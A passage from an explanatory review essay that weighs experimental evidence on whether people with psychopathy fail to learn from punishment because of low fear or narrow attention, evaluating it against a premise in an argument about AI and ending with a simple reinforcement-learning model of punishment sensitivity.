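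The men with psychopathy had learned enough to do much better than guessing, which would have produced errors on half the trials. When both objects lost points, they chose the smaller loss on about 78% of trials, and when one object gained points and the other lost them, they chose the gain more than 90% of the time. Choosing the smaller loss this often required knowing something about the sizes of the losses, so the 2004 result cannot mean that people with psychopathy are unable to tell how bad a penalty is. Perhaps they can compare two losses presented together, but do not let the size of a single loss hold them back.

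Blair and colleagues in 2006 also examined which psychopathic traits predicted errors on choices between losses. Factor 1, the interpersonal and emotional half of the checklist, predicted these errors, and adding Factor 2 did not improve the prediction. This result would be expected if shallow emotion caused the errors. But with only 40 men, all chosen for very high or low total scores, the two factors are hard to tell apart.

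That way of choosing participants probably also exaggerates the deficit. The men with psychopathy scored 32 on average and the comparison men scored 8, which is not far above an average person's score. The researchers left out everyone who scored between 20 and 30. Comparing prisoners with psychopathy to ordinary prisoners would probably show a smaller difference.

### Studies that found no deficit

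Some studies of male prisoners have not found the deficit. In 1964 Schoenherr altered Lykken's maze so that a man could avoid a shock only by giving up a correct response he had already learned. Men with psychopathy avoided shocks in this maze as well as others did. Blain doubts that this result is strong evidence, because the task put everyone in a double bind. The men with psychopathy still differed in other ways. When they could choose between mazes, they did not avoid the one that had given them shocks. When only part of a maze gave shocks, the comparison men tended to learn that part less well, but the men with psychopathy did not, so being undisturbed by shocks can apparently help with learning.

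Arnett and colleagues tested 31 prisoners with psychopathy and 32 without, all classified using the PCL-R. Each man pressed a button for some three-digit numbers and tried not to press it for others, winning or losing ten cents each time he pressed. The numbers came 8 to 14 seconds apart so that the researchers could record heart rate and sweating. The two groups learned equally well. The men with psychopathy had somewhat weaker bodily reactions to losing money, but the difference was of borderline significance. If the difference was real, these men learned from their losses without the usual bodily response, which is a difficulty for premise 3.

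Arnett and colleagues had not expected prisoners with psychopathy to show a learning deficit, because earlier work suggested that making them pause for even five seconds stops them from responding impulsively. If these prisoners learn normally when a task gives them time, they are not generally unable to learn from punishment.

Blain tested whether prisoners learned to avoid shocks, then compared those who had failed with those who had succeeded, rather than selecting men with psychopathy first. The men who had failed had all improved after an injection of adrenaline. To her surprise, they showed no more signs of psychopathy than the others. They also failed to avoid losing money, but they did learn to avoid actions that brought punishment to someone else, which one would not expect of callous people.

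Failure to avoid punishment is also fairly common outside prison. Blain cites a 1966 review that found as many as half of ordinary participants sometimes fail to learn avoidance in the laboratory. So doing badly in Lykken's maze doesn't show that a person has psychopathy, even if most people with psychopathy do badly in it.

The experiments so far tested only or mostly men. In 2001 Jennifer Vitale and Joseph Newman gave incarcerated women a task in which a response is rewarded at first but then punished more and more often. Men with psychopathy tend to keep responding for too long, but the women with psychopathy did not.

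In *Emotion facilitation and passive avoidance learning in psychopathic female offenders*, Vitale, MacCoon and Newman (2011) gave women the same task on which Newman had previously found a deficit in male prisoners. The task used two-digit numbers, with gains and losses of ten cents. The study concentrated on women with low anxiety, because the deficit in men is clearest among those with low anxiety. The 22 women with psychopathy made an average of 17.3 passive avoidance errors, and the 40 comparison women made 15.7. This difference of 0.18 standard deviations was not statistically significant.

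The researchers had counted women as having psychopathy from a PCL-R score of 24, since few women reach the usual threshold of 30. The result was similar at the usual threshold, which makes it less likely that the women were not psychopathic enough to show a difference. The 13 low-anxious women who reached 30 made 18.1 errors, compared with 15.8 in the comparison group, and this difference was not significant either.

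The samples of women are too small to rule out a deficit. The main comparison is compatible with anything from slightly better learning than other women to a deficit of about 0.7 standard deviations, but a deficit as large as the one in the English men who chose between losses would be surprising. A 2005 study that Vitale and colleagues cite also found the deficit in adolescent boys with relatively high scores on a measure of psychopathic traits, but not in girls. However, Epstein and colleagues linked psychopathy to passive avoidance errors in research that included women, although differences in intelligence explained some of the errors.

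Vitale and colleagues speculate that women may notice threats more automatically than men, which could compensate for whatever goes wrong in psychopathy. Whatever the explanation, the results in women are a problem for the view that poor learning from punishment explains psychopathic behaviour. In prison samples, women with psychopathy commit more crimes than other women, partly because crime raises a person's PCL-R score. But these women had ended up in prison even though they could learn not to press a button that cost them ten cents.

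### Did the participants care?

Losing 2,000 points in a computer game is a weak punishment if the points aren't worth money. The English prisoners who chose between objects learned their total at the end, but the paper does not mention any payment for points. A prisoner might reasonably have clicked on whatever he liked, or found gambling more fun than playing carefully. Arnett's experiment used real money, but this helps only a little, because a perfect performance would have earned $4.20, including the dollar each man started with.

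In 2006, Blair and colleagues considered whether the men with psychopathy were bored, tired or poorly paid. They rejected this explanation because it would not explain why the men did especially badly when both objects lost points. This is a good argument against the idea that the men cared about nothing in the game, but it is less convincing if, like many people playing games, they cared about winning but not about whether they lost 100 points or 800. The researchers also could not obtain full histories of drug use, which might have differed between the groups, though they knew of no evidence that drugs impair decisions about losses more than decisions about gains.

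A man may keep clicking on objects that lose points because he has not learned which ones they are, or because he knows and clicks on them anyway. He would make the same errors either way. Experimenters could often tell which explanation was right by asking each man at the end what every object was worth. If he knew, his learning was normal but the penalty did not deter him, which is much closer to what Cleckley described.

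The penalties in these experiments differ from legal ones in timing and certainty as well as size. Participants lose points within seconds of every mistake, whereas a prison sentence comes months after the crime, if the police catch the offender at all. Someone who learns well from immediate, certain losses might still ignore a distant, uncertain one, and someone who doesn't mind losing 2,000 points might be terrified of prison.

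Finally, participants had to discover the penalties for themselves, whereas Cleckley's patients already knew what would happen if they got caught stealing. Poor trial-and-error learning cannot explain why a person takes a risk he can describe in advance. On Lykken's hypothesis, he takes it because knowing the penalty does not frighten him. But the maze recorded only which levers the men pressed, so to test the hypothesis Lykken also needed to measure fear before the shock arrived.

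## Fear and other emotional responses

Lykken measured fear by sounding a buzzer that signalled an electric shock and recording how much the men's skin conductance rose. Those with psychopathy reacted less while they waited for the shock, according to *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal*, a 2025 study that also reviews earlier research on fear.

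On Lykken's low-fear hypothesis, this result explains the errors in the maze. According to the hypothesis, most people hold back because the threat of punishment causes an unpleasant bodily reaction. For example, a speeding driver sees a police car and knows he could be fined. His heart races and his palms sweat, and he slows down to relieve the discomfort. The hypothesis predicts that a driver with psychopathy would recognise the police car as well as anyone, but his body would hardly react, so he would keep speeding.

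An experiment that finds a weak bodily reaction provides only part of the evidence that a lack of fear keeps punishment from deterring someone. Researchers also have to show that the person knew harm was coming and that a stronger reaction would have held him back. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* traces the interest in fear to the observation that offenders with psychopathy are especially likely to reoffend, as if the threat of more punishment did not motivate them enough. But people reoffend for many reasons, so reoffending alone is weak evidence that they lack fear.

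### Waiting for a shock

Robert Hare, who later developed the PCL-R, published a test of the hypothesis in 1965. He divided participants into two groups of ten by their psychopathy scores on a questionnaire. He told them that they would see the numbers 1 to 12 in order and get an electric shock at 8. As the shock approached, skin conductance rose earlier, faster and further in the low-scoring group. Everyone knew when the shock would come, so the high scorers' weaker reaction was not due to ignorance.

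Hare used the same questionnaire scale as Schmauk, so his high scorers may not have met later definitions of psychopathy. When experimenters repeated the countdown with offenders, those with psychopathy showed little rise in skin conductance until just before the shock or loud noise.

*Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy* (Eisenbarth, Patrick and colleagues, 2026) describes Hare's proposal that people with psychopathy feel almost no fear of a threat until it is close, when their fear rises unusually steeply. Such a person might fear an imminent punch but feel little fear of a trial months away. The countdowns in the experiments were far shorter than the wait for a trial, so they are only indirect evidence about legal penalties.

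Hare later found that prisoners with more psychopathic features had weaker skin responses to an injection. Fear that rises steeply as punishment approaches would not explain this, because the needle was already there. Perhaps these prisoners found the injection less unpleasant. In more recent studies, people outside prison with high psychopathy scores tolerated more pain than others. Someone who minds a penalty less has less reason to fear it, so his mild reaction in advance could accurately reflect how much he will mind it.

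During a countdown, the hearts of people with psychopathy tend to speed up even though their skin conductance stays low. Hare suggested that they cope effectively with an approaching threat, which dampens their anxiety and reduces the threat's control over their behaviour. Ogloff and Wong (1990), in *Electrodermal and Cardiovascular Evidence of a Coping Response in Psychopaths*, tested this by recording both measures in two countdown tasks, and concluded that the men were coping. If they were right, the men begin to react to the threat and then shut it out, so premise 3's claim that the affect is missing is wrong. The penalty may still deter them no better than if they had not reacted at all.

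### Learning which face means pain

In a countdown, the experimenter announces the danger, whereas in fear conditioning a person learns from experience that a harmless signal comes before something painful. The signal then starts to cause a reaction by itself. In *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy* (2005), Niels Birbaumer and colleagues used neutral faces as the signals and pressure as the source of pain. They compared ten offenders with psychopathy, who were on parole or on bail awaiting trial, with ten healthy men from the community.

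The healthy men began to sweat when they saw the face that preceded the pain, and they rated it as more unpleasant. The men with psychopathy did neither, although they knew as well as the others which face preceded the pain and gave normal ratings of how arousing the faces were. Their brain scans also showed less activity than the healthy men's in regions linked to emotion.

This experiment comes closest to supporting the argument about AI, because the men correctly predicted a harm without having the usual bodily reaction. Their normal arousal ratings are some evidence against the claim that they felt nothing, though they may have given the answers they thought the experimenter expected.

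In *Fear conditioning in psychopaths* (2012), Rothemund and colleagues tested 11 criminals with psychopathy and 11 healthy men, using painful electric stimulation. The men with psychopathy again showed no stronger skin response to the face that signalled pain. Chen, Raine and Gao (2021) call weak fear conditioning a well-replicated finding in adult psychopathy.

But these two experiments together tested only 21 men with psychopathy, and neither included offenders without psychopathy. As with Schmauk's maze, the difference might therefore come from something common among offenders, such as heavy drug use. In groups this small, a weak response can also look like no response.

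### A blink that is hard to fake

People blink when they hear a sudden loud noise, and they normally blink harder if they are looking at something unpleasant, such as a picture of a mutilated body. The picture seems to prepare the body to defend itself. Because the blink is a reflex, participants would find it hard to fake a normal response to make a good impression.

In 1993, Patrick, Bradley and Lang published the best-known experiment of this kind on criminals with psychopathy. According to Eisenbarth and colleagues, unpleasant pictures did not make these men blink harder, and the difference was clearest in those with very high Factor 1 scores. The task did not depend on learning or on wanting a reward, so slow learning or a preference for reward would not easily explain the result. However, the pictures could not harm anyone, and a man who does not react to a photograph of a gun might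 still be afraid of a real one.

### The size of the difference

*Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues, 2019) pooled experiments that recorded bodily or brain responses to threat in male offenders. Across 12 studies with 1,112 men, those with higher Factor 1 scores tended to have weaker responses, with a correlation of -.22 (95% confidence interval -.28 to -.17). Neither Factor 2 scores (-.005, from nine studies) nor total scores (-.05) were related to threat responses.

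A correlation of -.22 means that Factor 1 scores could predict about 5% of the variation in men's responses to threat. Among the half of offenders with the higher Factor 1 scores, about 43% would react more strongly to threat than the typical offender, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The difference is larger than on tests of intelligence, impulse control or the ability to infer what others are thinking, but many callous men still have ordinary reactions to threat.

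The results of the 12 studies were consistent. A test found no publication bias, but such tests often miss it with so few studies, and the researchers used no unpublished data. Some of the correlations came from statistical models that included other predictors, and earlier research had found that adjusting for Factor 2 strengthens the relationship with Factor 1, so the figure for Factor 1 alone may be somewhat smaller.

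Kozhuharova and colleagues concluded that their findings are hard to reconcile with the low-fear hypothesis, in which weak fear is the core of psychopathy and leads to its other traits. They prefer a dual-process model, in which weak reactions to threat contribute to the interpersonal and emotional traits and poor self-regulation leads to the impulsive and antisocial traits.

This matters for premise 3 because researchers diagnose psychopathy from the total score. Factor 1 contributes at most 16 of the 40 points, and a man who scored the maximum on every other item would need only 6 of those 16 to reach the North American threshold of 30. He would count as having psychopathy even if he reacted to threats like anyone else. Researchers who find poor restraint in a "psychopathic" group therefore can't assume that its members lack fear.

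The researchers also suggest that people with high Factor 1 scores "will not be able to utilise aversive learning", and so need other kinds of treatment. Their own estimate doesn't support such an absolute claim, because a 5% share of the variation is only a tendency. The English prisoners who chose between losses also usually picked the smaller one.

### Does fear do the restraining?

If dread influences choices, people should sometimes accept pain early to get it over with. Experimenters gave prisoners and other people six choices between an immediate shock and one ten seconds later. Prisoners without psychopathy chose the immediate shock 82% of the time, and their preference for it grew with experience of waiting. Prisoners with psychopathy chose it about 56% of the time, close to chance, and their preference did not grow.

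This experiment measured a choice, so it is better evidence for the low-fear hypothesis than another measurement of sweating would be. But it had only 12 prisoners in each group. It also tested whether dread makes people choose to get an unavoidable shock sooner, while restraint requires dread to make them give up something they want.

A bodily reaction might also fail to deter someone who enjoys it. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal*, the 2025 study that reviewed Lykken's work, found that people with more of these traits tended to approach and evaluate frightening material in ways that suggested enjoyment. If someone enjoys the risk of arrest as many people enjoy the fear of riding a rollercoaster, a racing heart would be part of the attraction.

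Comparisons between people with and without criminal convictions are also suggestive. In 2001 Ishikawa and colleagues recruited men with relatively high PCL-R scores through employment agencies in Los Angeles. Eisenbarth and colleagues report that the recruits with convictions had weaker heart-rate responses to stress than other men, while those without convictions had stronger responses.

We would expect this if bodily alarm helped people stay out of trouble. But the unconvicted men also did better than the comparison group on a test of executive function, while the convicted men did worse. Either advantage could have kept the unconvicted men out of court. They may also have committed crimes without getting caught, so a clean record is poor evidence of restraint.

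Arnett's prisoners apparently learned to avoid losing money without the usual bodily response, which is evidence against the last step in Lykken's account, from fear to restraint. That step therefore has less support than the finding that the reaction is weak.

### Automatic reactions and felt fear

Most of these experiments measured men's skin, heart or eyelid responses, not whether they felt afraid. *An analysis of conscious fear and automatic threat response in psychopathy*, a University of Alabama thesis, notes that psychologists have often used "fear" for both the automatic reaction and the conscious experience.

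In 2016 Hoppenbrouwers, Bulten and Brazil reviewed the evidence on automatic responses to threat and on the feeling of fear separately. They found that people with psychopathy have impaired automatic responses to threat. The evidence that they feel less fear was much weaker, as Ramos, Lomba and colleagues note in *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* (2026). Unlike Kozhuharova and colleagues, the three reviewers found no significant relationship with either factor, perhaps because they included students and other people outside prison who rated their own traits.

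Yu Gao and colleagues asked 138 men recruited from employment agencies to give a two-minute speech about their worst faults. They recorded the men's heart rate and skin conductance and asked what bodily reactions they had felt. Among men with more psychopathic traits, especially interpersonal and emotional ones, these reports corresponded poorly to the recordings. The researchers called this "somatic aphasia", after Cleckley's comparison of psychopathy to a language disorder.

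Later studies only partly support the earlier findings. When Gao and colleagues had 114 students and other volunteers experience social exclusion, the disconnect was associated with impulsive traits instead. A study of 64 prisoners found no relationship between psychopathic traits and the ability to sense one's own heartbeat.

Ratings and behavioural measures have given weaker results than bodily measures. A meta-analysis comparing PCL scores with self-report questionnaires found only eight suitable studies that had used both. The correlation between psychopathy and emotional responses was close to zero with either measure. For Factor 1 scores from trained raters, it was .002 (95% confidence interval -.11 to .11).

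This result is compatible with the figure of -.22 because the tasks were so different. Those in the eight studies included naming emotions, gambling and trying to control one's feelings. Only one study used fear conditioning, and the meta-analysis included people's ratings from it but not bodily recordings. The result is still evidence against a deficit broad enough to affect performance on almost any emotional task.

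The agreement between the two kinds of measure also offers only limited reassurance, because measures of different traits can both be unrelated to a third variable. In some earlier research, people's own ratings of their interpersonal and emotional traits shared less than 3% of their variation with trained raters' scores.

Ramos and colleagues gave questionnaires to 144 men and 113 women in Portuguese prisons. Those who reported more psychopathic traits also reported more difficulty with their emotions. Affective traits were most strongly related to these difficulties, accounting for about 7% of the variation beyond age, sex and other background factors. But the difficulty most consistently associated with psychopathy was controlling intense negative emotions, which is hard to describe as a lack of emotion. The scale for affective traits was rather unreliable, and a tendency to admit faults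 could have raised scores on both questionnaires.

### The case against an emotional deficit

The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues published the strongest challenge to premise 3 in 2025. They reviewed 66 studies of empathy in 5,711 people whom raters had assessed with versions of Hare's checklist. Some studies used questionnaires or other empathy assessments, and others asked participants to recognise emotions in faces or videos. According to *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, Palo Alto University's summary of the review, 182 of the 1,672 results (about 11%) were statistically significant. The other 89% were null, meaning that the researchers detected no relationship.

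In studies with high statistical power, 89% of results were null, compared with 81% in low-powered studies. A real deficit should produce the opposite pattern, because high-powered studies are better able to detect it. Larsen and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the reported deficits were false positives. They also suspect that researchers tried different ways of analysing their data until something reached significance.

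They decided not to calculate an average effect because about half of the data would have been missing or partly guessed. More than a third of the studies had not reported all the statistics needed, and researchers had left out more than a fifth of the results altogether. Researchers are less likely to report details of a null result, so an average of the reported results would probably exaggerate the deficit.

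Counting significant results can miss small effects. If ten small studies each find a slight deficit but none is significant, the count is ten nulls, even though the studies together may be good evidence of a deficit. The 66 studies averaged 87 participants. In a study of that size, a true correlation of .3 would reach significance about 80% of the time, but one of .1 only about 15% of the time. The review is therefore strong evidence against a large general lack of empathy but weak evidence against a small one. The studies also averaged about 25 results each, so many results came from the same people and were not independent tests.

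An earlier meta-analysis of emotion recognition in faces and voices, which Kozhuharova and colleagues cite in support of their own findings, instead found that psychopathy was associated with poorer recognition of several emotions, and Factor 1 only with poorer recognition of fear. The dispute is partly about whether it is worse to average an incomplete set of results or to count null results without regard to their size. The tests are also limited, because someone can recognise sadness in a photograph without caring about it, and can falsely claim to care on a questionnaire.

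Larsen's criticism goes well beyond empathy. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), he uses research published between 1980 and 2024 to examine five common claims about people with psychopathy, including that they are especially dangerous, untreatable and neurologically abnormal. He concludes that the evidence either fails to support these claims or refutes them. He calls psychopathy a "zombie idea", which researchers hold on to because it is appealing even though it keeps failing tests. He wants courts and prisons to stop using the diagnosis, which can count against people in sentencing and parole decisions.

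According to Larsen, researchers have never documented anyone who clearly fits the whole description of a psychopath. If he is right, psychopathy cannot be used in the argument about AI as a known case of intact intelligence without emotion. The weaker claim that reasoning does not guarantee restraint could still hold. But researchers who blame a person's behaviour on missing emotion need more evidence than a checklist label that the emotion is missing.

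### The defence of the bodily findings

Eisenbarth and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, though not in direct reply to Larsen. They argue that psychopathy is a neurodevelopmental disorder, one that begins in childhood with differences in the brain and remains fairly stable. They cite a study in which adults with more psychopathic traits at age 28 had been less fearful and less inhibited at age 3. Years of crime, drugs and prison cannot have caused a difference in fear that was already present at that age. But the children also differed in inhibition, and the adults rated their own psychopathic traits.

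In the same review, Eisenbarth and colleagues concede that the evidence on social stress is mixed. In one study, psychopathy was unrelated to how much cortisol people produced under stress, and in another, people with more disinhibition and meanness produced less. Eisenbarth and colleagues wrote the review as a tribute to Hare and did some of the research it covers, so it is not a neutral assessment. Still, Larsen's empathy review did not test the startle and skin-conductance findings that Eisenbarth's review relies on most.

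Those findings are the best remaining support for premise 3. On average, male offenders with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy have somewhat weaker automatic reactions to threat, with a correlation of about -.2. Fear-conditioning studies suggest that some of them also know when pain is coming, but the studies are small. The evidence that people with psychopathy feel less fear is much weaker, and a large general deficit in empathy now looks unlikely.

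Weaker automatic reactions to threat may therefore contribute to poor restraint in some people with psychopathy, but the evidence doesn't justify the stronger claim that a lack of emotion is the cause. Even the weaker claim assumes that the weak reactions are an emotional problem. A man who is absorbed in something else may react weakly to a warning because he has barely noticed it.

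## Attention to warning signals during goal pursuit

The psychologist Joseph Newman has argued for decades that absorption of this kind is the main problem in psychopathy. When something unexpected turns up while they are pursuing a goal, most people pause briefly and take in the new information, which lets them adjust (or modulate) their response. Newman's response modulation hypothesis is that people with psychopathy tend to carry on without pausing, so they miss warnings that would frighten them if they paid attention.

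Suppose a man is walking out of a shop with a stolen coat when a security guard comes into view. Most thieves would think about the guard for a moment, and some would put the coat back. On Newman's hypothesis, a thief with psychopathy keeps his mind on leaving with the coat. If the guard catches him, he learns little from it, so he pays no more attention to the next guard and steals again. In Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Ask the Expert*, Newman explains that such people do not learn which circumstances predict punishment, because they pay too little attention to those circumstances.

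The hypothesis would explain how Cleckley's patients could tell a doctor the penalty for stealing and ignore it a week later. The doctor's question drew their attention to the penalty, but they had no such prompt while stealing. The hypothesis is a poorer fit for the young woman who stole things she had no use for, because Cleckley found hardly any goal in her behaviour that might have absorbed her attention.

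### Punishment with and without a reward

Newman and David Kosson's 1986 paper, *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, supports the hypothesis. Prisoners with psychopathy made more passive avoidance errors than other prisoners only when they could win money as well as lose it. In the version without rewards, prisoners lost money both for responding when they shouldn't and for failing to respond when they should.

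The men with psychopathy evidently cared about losing money when avoiding losses was their only task. This may also explain why Schmauk found no deficit when the punishment was losing money, since his maze offered no money to win. But each combination of version and group had only about 15 of the 60 men, so the contrast could be due to chance.

In *Response perseveration in psychopaths*, Newman (1987) had prisoners play a card game. They turned over cards one at a time, winning or losing money on each, and could stop whenever they liked. Most of the early cards won, but the odds got steadily worse, so anyone who played for too long lost his winnings. Men with psychopathy kept playing longer than the other prisoners. When the game made everyone wait a few seconds after each result, the men with psychopathy stopped at about the same point as the others.

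The pause did not change the odds or the amounts of money, so it should not have helped men who didn't care about losing. It could have helped men who cared but had not stopped to notice that they were losing. However, the pause also made the game slower and duller, so some men may have quit out of boredom.

A stronger desire for rewards among men with psychopathy could also explain the results of both experiments. Taking away the winnings removed the temptation as well as the distraction. To separate the two explanations, researchers had to keep the stakes the same and change only what the men were paying attention to.

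### Fear reactions and the focus of attention

In 2010 Newman, Arielle Baskin-Sommers and two colleagues used a version of the blink test, which Burley, Deriu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Emotional modulation of the pupil in psychopathy*. They showed 125 prisoners coloured letters on a screen. An electric shock sometimes followed a red letter but never a green one. The researchers used the prospect of a shock, instead of unpleasant pictures, to make people blink harder at a noise.

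In one part of the experiment, the men had to report each letter's colour, which made them attend to the threat. In the other, they reported something unrelated to the shocks, such as whether the letter was a capital. Men with more psychopathic traits reacted less to the red letters when the colour was irrelevant to their task, but psychopathy had no detectable relationship with the men's reactions when they had to report the colour. The results were much the same for Factor 1 scores, which Kozhuharova and colleagues had linked to weak reactions to threat.

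Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman (2011) narrowed down when the effect occurs in *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders*, which tested another 87 prisoners. They showed the men a coloured box and a separate letter, one a fifth of a second before the other. Psychopathy was associated with weaker reactions in only one of the four conditions, when the men had to report the letter and the letter came first. If the red box came first, men with psychopathy reacted on average like the others, even when the box had nothing to do with their task.

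However, when the men had to report the letter but the box came first, those with both high psychopathy scores and good working memory did react less. They apparently kept their minds on the coming letter despite the box, so greater mental ability may have made the warning less effective in this case.

*The interplay of attention and emotion* (Larson, Baskin-Sommers and colleagues, 2013) describes the proposed mechanism as an attention bottleneck. Once people with psychopathy have started on a task, information that does not serve it fails to get through. This would make them unusually hard to distract, but also likely to overlook danger.

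These results are difficult to reconcile with a simple absence of fear. The shocks and red signals were the same across tasks, and someone who cannot feel threatened should not start reacting to a red letter because an experimenter asks what colour it is. If Newman is right, premise 3 is wrong as it stands, because these men have the affect but warnings fail to trigger it while they are focused on another task.

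Weak fear is harder to rule out than missing fear. A man with mildly reduced fear might react normally to a threat only when he is concentrating on it, just as a person with mild hearing loss can follow a conversation in a quiet room but lose track of it at a party. But if that were the explanation, we would expect an ignored threat to have less effect on everyone, and the 87 prisoners as a group reacted about equally strongly in all four conditions.

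*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (2018) also supports Newman's view. It found that people with psychopathy could produce a wide variety of emotional responses when researchers asked them to try, even though they do not respond with appropriate levels of emotion in daily life.

Larson and colleagues repeated the 2011 task in a brain scanner with 24 prisoners who had psychopathy and 25 who did not. They concentrated on the amygdala, which is involved in reactions to threat. The men with psychopathy had a lower amygdala response only in the condition where the blink experiment had found a difference. In that condition, they also had more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex that help people stay focused on a task, and this statistically accounted for their lower amygdala response.

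The detailed results are less convincing, because the comparison men's amygdala activity in that condition was almost identical for red and green boxes. They showed no fear response that the men with psychopathy could have lacked. The groups differed because activity fell in the men with psychopathy when they saw a red box. If a bottleneck had kept the box from registering, their activity should have stayed the same. Larson and colleagues point out that demanding tasks often dampen the amygdala's response, and argue that the difference between the groups is still meaningful.

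*Fearlessness in Psychopathy*, a summary from the University of Wisconsin–Madison laboratory behind this research, overstates the evidence when it says the group has "convincingly demonstrated" that reduced fear results from a problem with early attention. Overlapping teams of researchers ran all three experiments, and none of the experiments measured whether a man who noticed a threat would give up something he wanted because of it.

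### Where the two explanations disagree

*Comparing the response modulation hypothesis and the integrated emotions system theory* (2018) notes that, under the response modulation hypothesis, emotional deficits are specific to certain situations. Under the low-fear hypothesis, a threat should produce a weak reaction wherever the person's attention is. The two hypotheses therefore predict different results on several kinds of test.

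| What the person encounters | Prediction if fear is weak | Prediction if attention is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A threat that is the focus of attention | Weak reaction | Normal reaction |
| A threat outside the current task | Weak reaction | Weak reaction |
| Neutral information outside the task | Normal attention | Too little attention |
| Something pleasant outside the task | Normal reaction | Weak reaction |

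The best evidence for Newman's account involves neutral information. In Drayton's study, prisoners with psychopathy were not distracted by what a cartoon figure could see when they reported what they could see themselves. Nothing in the task was frightening, so a lack of fear cannot explain the result. A tendency to ignore whatever the task does not require would explain it.

Burley and colleagues note that studies have repeatedly found larger deficits for negative emotional material than for positive. This suggests that attention isn't the whole problem. If it were, people with psychopathy should overlook a peripheral picture of puppies as readily as one of a snarling dog.

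The countdown experiments are also hard to explain with Newman's hypothesis. A man waiting for a shock at the number 8 has little else to think about, yet offenders with psychopathy sweated less than others. The English prisoners who had to choose between two losses did especially badly, even though comparing the losses was their whole task. Newman's supporters could answer that nobody knows what a man attends to during a countdown, but if they infer inattention from the weak reaction itself, no weak reaction could count against the hypothesis.

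Attention may also depend on fear. People look up at a snarling dog partly because it alarms them, so someone who is less easily alarmed may be slower to look up. Hoppenbrouwers, Munneke and colleagues (2017), in *Fearful Faces do Not Lead to Faster Attentional Deployment*, found that fearful faces did not draw attention more quickly in people with elevated psychopathic traits. If weak fear is the reason, it could cause people to miss warnings. But weak fear would not explain why people with psychopathy also overlook neutral information.

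Burley and colleagues tested 170 participants, mostly students at Cardiff University. The participants looked at frightening, pleasant and neutral photographs while an eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen when people are aroused. In one task they said whether each picture was emotional, and in the other whether it contained a person. Emotional pictures widened their pupils as expected, but boldness, meanness and disinhibition made no detectable difference to this response in either task.

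This result supports neither explanation, but it is not strong evidence against them. Few students have very high levels of psychopathic traits, and the second task may not have directed attention away from the threat, because anyone checking a photograph for people will notice that one of them is pointing a gun.

### The meta-analysis and Newman's reply

*The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy* (Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) combined 94 published and unpublished samples, totaling 7,340 participants. The average correlation between psychopathy and poor response modulation was .20. Psychopathy scores could therefore predict about 4% of the variation in how well people adjusted their responses.

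The correlation is close in size to the -.22 that Kozhuharova and colleagues found between Factor 1 and reactions to threat, so effect size does not clearly favor either explanation. The pattern partly matched Newman's prediction. The deficits appeared in emotionally neutral tasks as well as emotional ones, and they were related to both factors of psychopathy, whereas weak reactions to threat were related only to Factor 1.

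Smith and Lilienfeld nevertheless had serious doubts about the hypothesis. The size of the deficit varied with the task, the way researchers measured psychopathy, and participants' anxiety and race. Two checks suggested possible publication bias, in which case the true correlation could be below .20. In the wider literature, they also found several replicated findings about psychopathy that conflict with the hypothesis. They concluded that it is unlikely to be a complete explanation, at least in its present form, though they thought its newer, attention-based versions might be useful in treatment.

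Newman's group replied that Smith and Lilienfeld had confused the hypothesis with the tasks used to test it in their meta-analysis. The group also said that the two had misunderstood how the hypothesis developed, misread some of its predictions and made biased statements in favour of the low-fear hypothesis.

The first objection is good because passive avoidance errors can have several causes, so they are weak evidence for any one of them. But this makes the favourable average of .20 as hard to interpret as the failures. The changes in the hypothesis also somewhat weaken Newman's case. It began as a claim about people who persist in a rewarded response and became one about a bottleneck in the first fraction of a second of attention, and evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the other. None of the objections would remove the signs of publication bias.

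Weak emotion and narrow attention could also belong to different traits. PsyPost's *Brain responses reveal why certain psychopathic traits inhibit empathy* describes an experiment in which people who were both bold and mean had weaker brain responses associated with processing complex emotions. Disinhibition was unrelated to any of the emotional or attentional measures. This is surprising if narrow attention causes impulsivity in people with psychopathy, although the experiment used distressing pictures and no direct threats.

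Someone who notices a penalty and dislikes it may still not change his behaviour. He also has to revise what he expects to happen next time. If each loss changes that expectation only slightly, he will need many more losses than other people before he stops.

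## Learning models and brain responses to punishment

Psychologists describe this kind of revision with a short equation. Suppose a man is playing a game in which he loses a point if he presses a button when a certain shape appears. V is the outcome he expects from pressing. It starts at 0, because he knows nothing about the shape, and he updates it after each press:

V ← V + α(ρr − V)

The outcome, r, is −1 for the lost point. Punishment sensitivity, ρ (rho), is how much the loss matters to him. At 1 the loss counts in full, and at 0.5 it counts half as much. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the outcome he received and the one he expected. The learning rate, α (alpha), is the fraction of that error he adds to his expectation. With a learning rate of 0 he would never learn, and with a rate of 1 he would always expect the latest outcome to repeat.

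Another equation gives the probability that he will press the button next time:

P(press) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βV + b)))

Here β (beta) is how strongly his expectations influence his choices, and b is his bias toward pressing, regardless of what he expects to happen. If V and b are both 0, he presses half the time.

### How different problems produce the same errors

Suppose β is 3. A typical learner has a learning rate of 0.5, a punishment sensitivity of 1 and no bias. His first loss lowers V to −0.5, the second to −0.75 and the third to −0.875. After that he presses only 7% of the time.

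Three other people have also lost three points, and each still presses 31% of the time. The slow learner has a learning rate of only 0.1. The indifferent learner has a normal learning rate, but losses matter less than a third as much to him (ρ = 0.31). The hasty learner has the same expectations as the typical learner but a strong bias toward pressing (b = 1.81).

| Learner | V after 3 losses | Presses | V after 10 losses | Presses |
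|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | −0.88 | 7% | −1.00 | 5% |
| Slow | −0.27 | 31% | −0.65 | 12% |
| Indifferent | −0.27 | 31% | −0.31 | 28% |
| Hasty | −0.88 | 31% | −1.00 | 23% |

After three losses, an experimenter could not tell the slow, indifferent and hasty learners apart by counting their errors. By the tenth loss, the slow learner is catching up with the typical one. The indifferent learner has stopped improving because he has already learned that the loss isn't very bad for him. The hasty learner has also leveled off, but the experimenter could have identified him at the start because he pressed 86% of the time before he had any reason to.

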